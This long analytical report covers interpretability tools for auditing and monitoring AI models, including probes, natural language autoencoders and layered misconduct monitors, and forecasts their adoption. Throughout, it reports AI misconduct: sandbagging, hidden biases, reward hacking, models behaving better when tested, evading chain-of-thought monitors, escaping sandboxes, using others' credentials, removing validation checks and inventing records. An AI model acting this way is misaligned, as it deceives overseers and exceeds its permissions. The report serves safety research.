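The probes did better than anything else in the first phase. Cedar's deception scores were high across many tests, more consistently than any other model's. But the blue team had good reasons not to trust the probes enough to act on them, so the correct result on Cedar helped it very little. Harmless habits such as double negatives set off the probes in Baobab and Oak. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small sample of ordinary conversations, but not when the researchers later used a larger and more varied sample.

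Training on the same test was the most effective method. Cedar's scores jumped after training on a single worked example. The blue team ran out of time to try the method on Oak, whose score would have risen by 35 percentage points on the one test where it sandbagged. Even this method couldn't reliably distinguish sandbagging models from others, since Baobab, which wasn't sandbagging, gained 10 points on a hard science test. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Training changes the model's weights, so it would arguably count as looking inside the model under the audit criterion for 2035, even though nobody reads an activation or learns why the model did badly.

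They don't give error rates, because ten models (five of them from a practice game) and a single blue team are too few.

### Fifty-six faulty models and an AI auditor

Games with human auditors are slow, and nobody can play the same one twice. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways and combined each way with two kinds of training against confessing, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The agent could always chat with the model. In each set-up it also had one extra tool, and it ran 16 times on every model. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

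The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which was black-box. With that tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, the target continued them as plain text, and the agent read the results. The next two tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, were also black-box.

Tools that used the model's internals helped only on the easiest models, where five such tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they made the agent slightly worse. One tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3% because the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

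Part of the problem was that the agent did not always follow up on clues. One group of models cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only on the test cases. A sparse autoencoder turned up features about the format of competitive programming problems, which was a useful clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A sparse autoencoder helped more in another case, where a model was biased against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with two black-box tools.

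This result seriously weakens the idea that internal access makes audits much better, though a better agent might narrow the gap. The scores also make every tool look better than it is, because the agent can get credit even when nine of its ten accusations are wrong, which would be poor work from a human auditor. And because all 56 models had a fault, the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would accuse a model without one.

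### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic released its newest auditing tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in May 2026. An NLA is a pair of language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. The idea is that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of the information in it.

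The first model, the verbaliser, gets a fixed prompt with the activation $h$ inserted where one of the tokens would normally go, and writes an explanation $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The second model, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It reads $z$, never sees $h$, and produces an estimate $\hat{h}$. The error is the squared distance between the two, averaged over many activations:

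$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

Untrained copies produce nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train them on summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, writes after reading snippets of text. Each summary describes what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of the snippet. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries.

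The two then train together. The verbaliser writes explanations, and the reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to reduce its error. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller error. A penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting too far from normal language.

The developers measure quality as the fraction of variance explained:

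$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1. The warm start reaches about 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8. A score of 0.7 means the error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average.

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of that model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if it had classified the user as a Russian speaker despite the English question. The researchers followed this lead and confirmed it by finding training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

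The researchers also tested the method on a model organism like the one from the 2025 game, with an AI agent as auditor. The agent succeeded if it established that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agent sometimes found the cause | No reliable help |
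| All of it | Higher success rate | No reliable help |
| Only the part with the invented documents | No benefit, since searching was enough | No reliable help |

The result without training data is the important one, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen it with earlier tools. The success rate was still low, at 12% to 15% compared with under 3% for the baselines, according to Noqta, a website that summarised Anthropic's figures. If runs were independent, an auditor would need 19 to 24 of them for a 95% chance that at least one found the cause, and would then have to work out which report was correct.

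The test also made the NLA's task easier, because the researchers read the layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's individual habits but not their common cause. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

### What Opus 4.6 didn't say

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters to auditors because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. This recognition appears in some models' reasoning, but a model could also recognise a test without its reasoning showing it.

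Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response by Opus 4.6, produced an explanation of the model's activations at each token, and had another model check the explanations for signs that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. They flagged a response if at least one of the 50 explanations showed such a sign. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer and declined. In the example the researchers give, it wrote nothing about a test, but an explanation of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

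They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its text. Noqta reports rates of about 16% for tests involving destructive code and 26% for a set of coding problems, compared with under 1% for real conversations with users.

For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat 4% as a rough noise floor. With only 50 sessions, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with a rate of 6% or 7% may not differ from ordinary use, while the higher rates are stronger evidence of a difference.

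The measure can also miss cases where the model says outright that it is being tested. Across the blackmail test, the model mentioned being tested more often than the explanations did, apparently because 50 random tokens from a long response seldom include the relevant passage. Even tokens right next to the remark gave no sign of it. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure only to compare one evaluation with another.

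### Objections to the method

NLA explanations sometimes include made-up details. For example, an explanation of an activation from a text on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims that stayed roughly flat during training. They advise auditors to read for themes, to trust a claim more when it recurs across neighbouring tokens, and to check facts against the original text. This advice is sensible, but it works best for claims about the text, which the auditor can read anyway. Auditors have no equivalent source for checking claims about the model's intentions.

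Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training goal is at fault. A sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly, much as a wrong nickname can identify the right person.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) supports them with an experiment that used the reconstructor as a judge, which should favour the method. The true explanation beat explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against a rival that differed only in one false claim, it won 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points. That is too close to the 50% expected by chance to show that the reconstructor could tell the two apart, though the test covered only 35 cases and a single NLA.

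Training can reduce the problem. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the training goal so that an explanation has to fit the whole range of activations compatible with it. This curbed the growth of invented claims in three families of open models. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones for a short period at the end of training, which improved accuracy substantially. An earlier attempt to do this throughout training had made the explanations vague, since vague claims are less likely to be wrong.

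The dependence on one layer, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, looks easier to fix. When Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers at once, it became better at reporting information found mainly in early layers and did about as well as before, or better, on the other tests. They used an open model with 8 billion parameters, so the fix still needs to be tested on a frontier model.

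The computation NLAs require seriously limits their use. A probe adds almost no computation, while an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens of output, and the developers consider it impractical to do this for much longer transcripts. They run the NLA on selected passages and follow up with methods that are more rigorous or need less computation. Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over a stretch of text so that one explanation could cover it. This helped when a sign was present throughout the stretch, as when a model had invented a record, but hurt when the sign was concentrated in one place.

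The hardest objection is that nobody can observe what a model believes, so nobody can grade the explanations against it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues responded with indirect tests. When they made prompts more realistic, signs of evaluation awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations. The signs also rose when they pushed the model's activations towards the idea of a test, and fell when they pushed them away from it. This is decent evidence that the explanations reflect something real, but it doesn't show how often individual explanations are right.

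Bazzani and Mossing built tests with known answers. In one, a small model with a broken tool invented a record without disclosing it, and the researchers checked whether the explanations described the record as fake. When the model had invented nothing, about 1% of explanations still described a record as fake, so an auditor who reads several hundred explanations should expect a few false positives. They also found that some scores on audit-like tests fell with longer training while the reconstruction score kept improving, so a better reconstruction score doesn't necessarily mean a better auditing tool. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes the reconstruction score as the main criterion that users of NLAs apply.

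Looking inside a model may also help auditors less than they hope. Bazzani and Mossing cite work in which several tools of this kind, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

### From planted faults to natural ones

Planted faults could be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant them by briefly training the model on one subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this alters a small, readable part of the model. A fault that develops over months of ordinary training might be spread across much more of the model.

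The sandbaggers in UK AISI's game could also be harder to find than real ones, because they had learned to underperform as a reflex. A model that worked out for itself when to sandbag might have to reason about it, and that reasoning could appear in its chain of thought or activations. Taylor and colleagues suspect that probes would work better on a model with a clear idea of what it was doing, but they acknowledge that a real sandbagger might have no such idea, or might resist attempts to bring out its ability.

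AuditBench provides the best evidence on whether audit results carry over from planted faults to natural ones, because it planted the same behaviours in different ways. Average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Since success varied this much with the way a behaviour was planted, there is little reason to expect the results to carry over neatly to faults that nobody planted.

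The Opus 4.6 audit did involve natural faults, and the NLA was useful there. But people had already noticed the stray Russian in the model's answers before the NLA helped explain it. Finding a fault that has left no trace in behaviour is a different task. Unstated evaluation awareness is the closest example, but nobody can check that finding directly. Success on model organisms therefore probably carries over to explaining known faults, but there is little evidence that it carries over to discovering unknown ones.

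### When a clean result means something

An auditor who finds a fault can confirm it by other means, as Anthropic did with the training data. An auditor who finds nothing has only the track record of the method to go on. Let $p$ be the chance of a serious fault before the audit, $m$ the share of faults that the audit misses, and $f$ the share of sound models that it wrongly flags. After a clean result, the chance of a fault is

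$$\frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose that $p$ is 10% and, generously, that the audit never flags a sound model.

| Share of faults the audit catches | Experiment with that rate | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | NLA agent, at the top of Noqta's range | 8.6% |
| 22% | Average tool on AuditBench's hardest models | 8.0% |
| 58% | Best tool on AuditBench | 4.5% |
| 91% | None | 1.0% |
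| 99% | None | 0.1% |

A clean result from the NLA agent would barely change anyone's estimate of the risk that a model is faulty. For a clean result to lower that risk from 10% to 1%, an audit has to catch about 91% of faulty models, or more than 95% if it also flags half of all sound ones. UK AISI's blue team fell far short of this. Over the two phases it cleared three models, and two of them were sandbagging.

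Demonstrating such a rate takes many models. To be 95% confident that an audit catches at least 91% of faults, researchers would have to try it on 32 independent faulty models and catch every one. If the audit missed one, they would need 51. AuditBench has enough models, but they aren't independent, because they come from one base model and have only 14 behaviours among them, and all their faults are planted. Nobody has 32 frontier models with confirmed natural faults. Developers could start a collection by keeping the faulty early versions that they now correct and discard, and recording what was wrong with each.

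The audit criterion for 2035 sets no minimum detection rate, so tools that give good leads are enough to meet it, and auditors already have those. The remaining obstacles are mostly limited access and reluctance to publish. Certification is harder because a certificate is in effect a statement that no problems were found. A standards body could require certifiers to examine a model's internals before anyone knows how much such an examination misses, but the certificate would offer more assurance than the science supports.

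## Where developers already use interpretability

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all run activation probes on real traffic or workloads. Google and Anthropic use them to detect users seeking dangerous help. OpenAI uses them to detect misconduct by its own models, which is harder, and supplements the probes with three more stages that analyze text and logs. Less public information is available about white-box audits.

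"No evidence" in the table means only that. The developer may do more than it has disclosed.

| Developer and date | Method | Use | Coverage | After a flag | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, by January 2026 | Activation probes | Requests for help with cyberattacks | User-facing Gemini, share unclear | Google can apply a safeguard before the model continues | No evidence |
| Google, September 2026 | "Introspection probes", among other defences | Protecting Gemini 4 Argon while it runs | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
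| Anthropic, December 2025 | Probe, then a language-model classifier | Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, in the background | The classifier checks the exchange, and the system can refuse | Paid attackers tested it |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | Natural language autoencoder | Audit before release | Claude Opus 4.6 | Researchers look for confirmation elsewhere | No evidence |
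| OpenAI, October 2026 | Probes as the first of four layers | Misconduct by its own models | Some workloads, but not frontier training runs or internal Codex traffic | Another model reviews the activity | METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of the monitoring |
| xAI, April 2026 | Input filter, no evidence that it reads activations | Chemical and biological requests | Grok 4.20, share unclear | Refusal | No evidence |

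The table does not cover Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba. This is a serious gap for the forecast because the monitoring criterion for 2035 requires four of the five leading developers, so Google, Anthropic and OpenAI could not satisfy it on their own. The date may therefore depend more on when a fourth developer qualifies than on the companies that publish the most about probes.

xAI is the only candidate for that place in the table, and it was some way behind in April. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) mentions real-time safety monitoring as a measure to explore, alongside an input filter that already refuses almost all direct requests about restricted chemical and biological knowledge. The card's own figures show where monitoring would help. Grok 4.20 almost never complied with harmful requests in chat, even when users tried to jailbreak it. On AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent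 will carry out harmful tasks, its violation rate was 30%, and on AgentDojo, planted instructions succeeded 33% of the time. xAI may have added monitors since then.

### Google's probes among its other defences

Kramár and colleagues say Google uses probes in "user-facing instances of Gemini", which could mean all of them or only some. Outsiders can't tell which, so they don't know whether Google already meets the monitoring criterion's 90% threshold.

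The 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon lists introspection probes among the defences that run while the model is in use, according to *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's blog review of the report. These are probably activation probes. The list also includes language models prompted to judge text, fine-tuned versions of them, fixed text patterns, classifiers that work on numerical summaries of text, and chain-of-thought monitors. thezvi would have liked more detail but accepts that Google keeps the description vague to protect trade secrets. Readers still can't tell how many attacks would get through without the probes.

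Google relies on text to detect misconduct by the model itself. Its monitors read an agent's chain of thought and actions and can call in a dedicated response team. Google considers chain-of-thought monitoring one of its most effective techniques. However, thezvi also reports that Argon can often defeat this monitoring when it has a reason to, though it then does worse on hard tasks. If later models can hide their reasoning without doing worse, Google will have a stronger motive to use probes to detect model misconduct too.

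A developer that relies on a model's text can also misread its own progress. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that alerts about serious behaviour that conflicted with instructions fell by almost 80% when Google's teams used Carbon for coding. The drop could mean that Carbon behaves better or that it is harder to monitor. Google's framework for Carbon includes monitoring its reasoning, and a second measure that doesn't depend on what the model writes, such as a probe, would help to separate these explanations.

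### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI began with a monitor that read text. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reported that in March 2026 GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed the reasoning and tool use of the company's internal coding agents after each session and sent suspicious cases to people. On 29 October OpenAI published a description of a much larger system, which Diario TI's *OpenAI* and NDTV Profit summarised.

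| Layer | What runs | What it examines | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | Patterns in the model's activations | Flagged activity goes to layer 1, with a random 5% of the rest |
| 1 | A reviewing model | The agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use | Suspicious activity goes to layer 2 |
| 2 | An investigating agent, which can run code in isolation | The agent's whole available history | It reports the case, alerts a person, or passes it to layer 3 |
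| 3 | An automated investigation, for sensitive workloads | The transcript compared with network logs, other system records and past incidents | The security investigator decides whether to alert a person |

Only layer 0 is interpretability in the sense used here. From layer 1 onwards, the system examines what the agent wrote and did. Layer 2 has two versions, a security investigator and an alignment investigator. The security investigator looks for cases that may need someone to step in, such as an agent that has escaped its sandbox (the isolated environment it is supposed to stay in). The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it does no immediate harm.

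A loss of confidence in chain-of-thought monitoring seems to have sped up OpenAI's adoption of probes. *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces a passage, apparently from OpenAI, about how much harder GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become to monitor. According to the passage, similar declines in future models would soon leave the company much less confident of detecting many forms of misconduct, and activation monitoring was among the alternatives under investigation. Cost probably played a part as well, since OpenAI was extending its monitoring to far more activity.

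### What the probes contribute

OpenAI sets its probes to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms. It adds the 5% sample because it is still finding out whether the probes can detect new kinds of misconduct.

Let $r$ be the share of misconduct that the probes flag, and $R$ the share that the reviewing model recognises once it has the case in front of it. If the reviewer does equally well on flagged and unflagged cases, the two layers together catch

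$$\bigl(r + 0.05\,(1-r)\bigr)\,R$$

With $r$ at 80%, the part in brackets is 81%, so the sample adds only one percentage point. Its real value is in measurement. Each case the reviewer finds in the sample represents about 20 that the probes let through, because OpenAI examines one in 20 of the unflagged cases. If the reviewer found three, the company could estimate that the probes had missed around 60. It would otherwise have little systematic evidence about what its probes overlook. (Misconduct that the reviewer also fails to recognise stays out of the count.)

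The part in brackets can never exceed 1, so a system with probes in front can't catch more than the same reviewer would if it read everything, and it will usually catch less. The probes save computation. If they flag 5% of all activity, the reviewer reads that 5% and a twentieth of the other 95%, or 9.75% in total. OpenAI then avoids about 90% of the computation a full review would take, and can use the savings to monitor more workloads. In this design, "in use" means that the probes make monitoring practical, while the language models do most of the judging. Anthropic's system gives its probe a larger role, since the probe's score also counts in the final decision.

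NDTV Profit attributes the exemption for frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic to the probes' sensitivity, which could mean either that they flag nearly everything and so save nothing, or that they miss too much to be safe on important workloads. In either case, OpenAI runs a full review on some of the workloads it has most reason to worry about.

OpenAI hasn't published $r$ or $R$. It tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, and reports that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. The company acknowledges that part of this advantage comes from having tuned the instructions for Sol. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's post gives no detection rates.

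### Coverage, speed and false alarms

For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors all reinforcement-learning runs, all evaluations and all environments where the model can use tools. It also monitors most workloads of models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes monitoring across most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments with tools. These statements cover monitoring as a whole, so they don't show what share is monitored with probes.

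Customers get a different version, which covers tool use by models above the critical cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. What it can examine depends on the kind of request and on privacy commitments to the customer. It can pause a conversation, but it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. This version is the one that matters for the 2035 criterion, and neither press report establishes that it uses probes.

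Where OpenAI allows the system to page staff, high-priority alerts usually reach them within 15 minutes. The company is moving towards reviewing frontier training and internal Codex activity at least every 30 minutes. It is also building a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. If these delays occur one after another, an unattended problem could run for about 75 minutes before the automatic pause. Some critical alerts can already stop a workload sooner.

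Most alerts from outside frontier training wait for working hours, mainly because of false alarms. A 40-hour working week covers about 24% of the week, so if incidents began at random times, about three-quarters would begin when nobody was due to respond. More accurate probes wouldn't solve this by themselves, because later stages of monitoring determine whom to wake. But combining the probe's score with the reviewer's, as Anthropic does, could reduce the false alarms that reach people.

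### The replay and a real catch

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. Even the 75-minute delay mentioned above would have left plenty of time before the breach.

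This evidence is encouraging but limited. OpenAI ran the replay itself, with no published independent validation, and it already knew what the agents had done when it improved the monitors. The original attack also began in cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI hadn't switched on its misconduct monitors, so even a perfect monitor would have detected nothing there. Using ordinary monitors in more places may therefore help more than developing better ones.

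A real incident in September is stronger evidence that the monitoring works. During a training run, a model found a way onto the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to examine it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened containment. But OpenAI doesn't use the probes in frontier training runs. The pause suggests that this was one of those runs, and if so, interpretability played no part in the company's best public example of catching a problem live.

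OpenAI also tries not to teach its models to hide misconduct. If a model earned less reward whenever its reasoning revealed misconduct, it could learn to continue the misconduct without revealing it in its reasoning. So when a monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI keeps the sample and leaves the reward unchanged. Google likewise avoids training directly against its monitors.

The same danger applies to probes, since training could in principle change a model's activations until an old probe stops working. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* points out that neither Google's nor Anthropic's study dealt with this, because both were about misuse. Keeping the monitors' results out of the reward removes the most direct pressure on a model to evade them, but some may remain. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that flags during reinforcement learning help the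 company decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. Models that set off fewer flags are therefore more likely to be kept, whether they behave better or are better at hiding bad behaviour.

### White-box evidence before a release

Anthropic has used evidence from inside its models to examine evaluation awareness, which is hard to study with behavioural tests. Exame's *DeepMind troca ambição de decifrar redes neurais por abordagem pragmática na IA* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hid signs of misalignment when it noticed that it was being tested, and that scientists found ways to reduce the problem without having to understand the model's motives. This second-hand account gives no rates, so it is weak evidence about how much the model's behaviour depended on noticing the test.

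The general way to measure that dependence is to suppress the recognition and see what changes. Researchers compare a model's activations on texts that look like tests with its activations on ordinary texts, and take the average difference as a direction $v$. While the model works through a test, they replace each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. If the model misbehaves more often with $h'$ than with $h$, its good conduct may have depended partly on knowing about the test.

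The comparison needs a control, because disturbing a model's activations can cause odd behaviour, such as the false confessions on AuditBench, for unrelated reasons. Researchers can subtract a random direction of the same size as $v$ and compare the rate of misconduct with the rate after subtracting $v$. If the rates are 3% with the random direction subtracted and 9% with $v$ subtracted, the 6-point difference is the better estimate of the effect of removing the sense of being tested. $v$ might still represent something broader, such as fiction or artificiality.

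Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 using natural language autoencoders, which helped trace the model's stray use of Russian to faulty training data. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* considers these tools already worth including in pre-release audits, as long as auditors use them to generate hypotheses and check the results independently. That fairly describes the Opus 4.6 case. Neither the Opus 4.6 account nor the Sonnet 4.5 account connects a white-box finding to a decision to delay or cancel a release. A finding can be useful without affecting the release date, since a developer can repair faulty data and still release on schedule.

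OpenAI has tackled the same problem mostly without looking inside the model. *How we measure alignment* lists fixed tests, observation of models at work, and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave, none of which requires access to activations. To deal with evaluation awareness, the company compared how models respond to warnings in tests and in production. Models that did a lot of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, the opposite of what most people would expect. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production, so the test remained useful for ranking them.

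In another method, OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has different models continue from the same point. For agents, a separate language model simulates the software tools, using a snapshot of the original files and records of what the tools returned. The scenario starts from real work, so it contains fewer artificial clues. But inconsistent answers from the simulated tools can still reveal that it is a test, and OpenAI expects more capable models to notice them more easily. White-box methods could then become more attractive, if researchers have shown that they measure evaluation awareness reliably.

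OpenAI's auditing agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. The company plans to make this kind of auditing a core source of evidence for its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. OpenAI has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because meeting the company's safety standards required more time. If behavioural evidence remains good enough for decisions like that, the company can keep releasing models without meeting the audit criterion for 2035.

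OpenAI may already use interpretability in a small way when it tests models for dangerous capabilities. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes the company on using probes to identify refusals in these tests. A model that refuses a question may still know the answer, so OpenAI counts each refusal as a success, which gives a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 25, the upper limit is 65%. The quotation doesn't establish that the probes read activations. If they do, interpretability already affects a number that matters for release, though only by identifying refusals.

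### Outside the laboratories

A company that buys access to a closed model normally receives text but not activations, so it can't build its own probe. It can build one for an open model, whose weights anyone can download. Duan and Khatri both worked with small open models, but their studies were tests on prepared data, and a good result there doesn't mean that anyone relies on the method in production.

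OpenAI's alerts to business customers are closer to production use. OpenAI chooses the monitor and the threshold, and the customer's security team responds to the alerts. Interpretability could spread widely this way without giving customers any new ability to look inside a model. For example, a bank could routinely act on alerts without knowing whether a probe or a language model had raised them.

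### What developers choose to publish

Companies have more reason to announce a method that works than one they tried and dropped, so the published record probably overstates how often interpretability succeeds. They also have reasons to keep a good safeguard secret, because attackers can study published details and competitors can copy them. That would make actual use wider than the record suggests. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

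In March, OpenAI described its monitor as running across standard internal deployments. The Hugging Face attack showed that it didn't run during cybersecurity evaluations, though a reader could easily have assumed that it did. Even an accurate statement of coverage can mislead, and it is useful for a forecast only if it also lists what the monitor doesn't cover.

The three companies did not adopt probes independently. Kramár and colleagues cite two Anthropic studies as evidence that probes are promising, and one of the designs they compared came from Anthropic. The three adoptions are therefore weaker evidence that probes are worth having than three separate discoveries would be. Developers who read each other's work can adopt a method within months of one another, so a fourth adopter is more likely than if the three had decided in isolation. They could also abandon the method together if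 one of them found a serious weakness.

The record contains the least evidence on how much a method matters. The best evidence would come from a trial in which a developer switched off its probes for a random part of its traffic, then had a stronger monitor examine all of it. Comparing missed cases and cost with and without probes would show what the probes contribute. Kramár and colleagues came close by comparing probes, language models and combinations of the two on the same test data, but results from a test set assembled by researchers can't establish the effect on real traffic.

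### From first paper to production

Kramár and colleagues trace linear probes to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016. Google had probes in production by January 2026, a lag of nine to ten years. For most of that time, though, there was little for probes to protect. ChatGPT was released only in November 2022, about three years before Google announced that it was using probes.

The lag is much shorter for newer designs. Google's researchers selected a probe that combines two techniques, attention probes and averaging over neighbouring tokens, which they trace to papers from 2025. Their findings informed Google's deployment within about a year of those papers, although the researchers don't say which design Google deployed.

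| Method | First publication | First documented use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 2016 | Probes in production at Google, by January 2026 | 9 to 10 years |
| Attention probe | 2025 | Informed the same deployment | About a year or less |
| Natural language autoencoder | May 2026 | Audit of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 | About three months before publication |

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders before publishing the method, which makes the lag from publication to use negative. This is likely to happen again when a company both invents a tool and needs it, so publication dates can be a poor starting point for a forecast. New tools are also easier to use in an audit than in production, because a few researchers can try an experimental tool on one model, while a production monitor has to run on everyone's requests with little compute.

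A table of successes leaves out methods that haven't reached production, such as sparse autoencoders. Even with them included, the record is far too short to supply a base rate. Linear probes reached production after about 9.5 years, and sparse autoencoders haven't after about three. If we crudely assume that every method has the same constant chance of adoption each year, one adoption in 12.5 combined years implies a rate of 8% a year, which would give a new method a 51% chance of adoption within nine years. But with only one adoption, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 45% for the yearly rate, and from 2% to 98% for the nine-year chance.

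No developer has deployed the strong form of embedding, a verified explanation of why a model acts as it does, so its lag cannot be calculated. Exame reported in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from reverse-engineering neural networks to problems with measurable results, and that it preferred the simplest method that worked. That policy favours probes and should bring forward the weak form of embedding, but it leaves fewer people at a leading laboratory working on the strong form.

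## What laws, standards and outside auditors require

None of the main laws and codes on frontier AI requires a developer to examine a model's activations, and no law made Google, Anthropic or OpenAI run probes. The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest, because it calls for giving evaluators access to activations where appropriate. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028, but the auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, which they can do without looking inside a model.

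| Rule | Applies from | Whom it covers | Monitoring | Outside audit | Look at internals | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Required after release, method left open | Outside evaluation before release, with exemptions | Access to activations where appropriate | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
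| Illinois SB 315 | January 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Incident reports | Every year | Not required | $3 million |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | As in Illinois | Incident reports | Not required | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | As in Illinois | Incident reports | Not required | Not required | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
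| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Six companies | Internal controls | External auditor | Not mentioned | None |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe $600 million under the EU's 3% rule. In Illinois it could owe only $3 million, according to da Costa's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. Neither Illinois nor New York lets private parties sue under its law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, so a customer or campaign group couldn't use either law to sue a developer over a superficial audit.

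### Europe's Code of Practice

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model has to evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Companies can meet these duties by signing the voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (July 2025) contains the detailed commitments. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 providers.

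A company can refuse to sign the Code of Practice, as Meta did in 2025, but it must then show the Commission that it meets the Act's duties in some other way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, from 2 August 2026 the Commission could request information, demand access to models and order recalls. Models released before August 2025 have another year to comply.

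The Code requires "post-market monitoring", meaning that signatories must gather information after release to find out whether a model's risks are still acceptable. They can use feedback forms, bug bounties, public leaderboards or analysis of logs, and information that arrives weeks late can still serve the purpose. Checking a model while it runs falls under a separate commitment to adopt suitable safety mitigations. The Code lists eight examples of these, including monitoring and filtering a model's inputs or outputs. Either a probe or a classifier that reads only text would fit that example.

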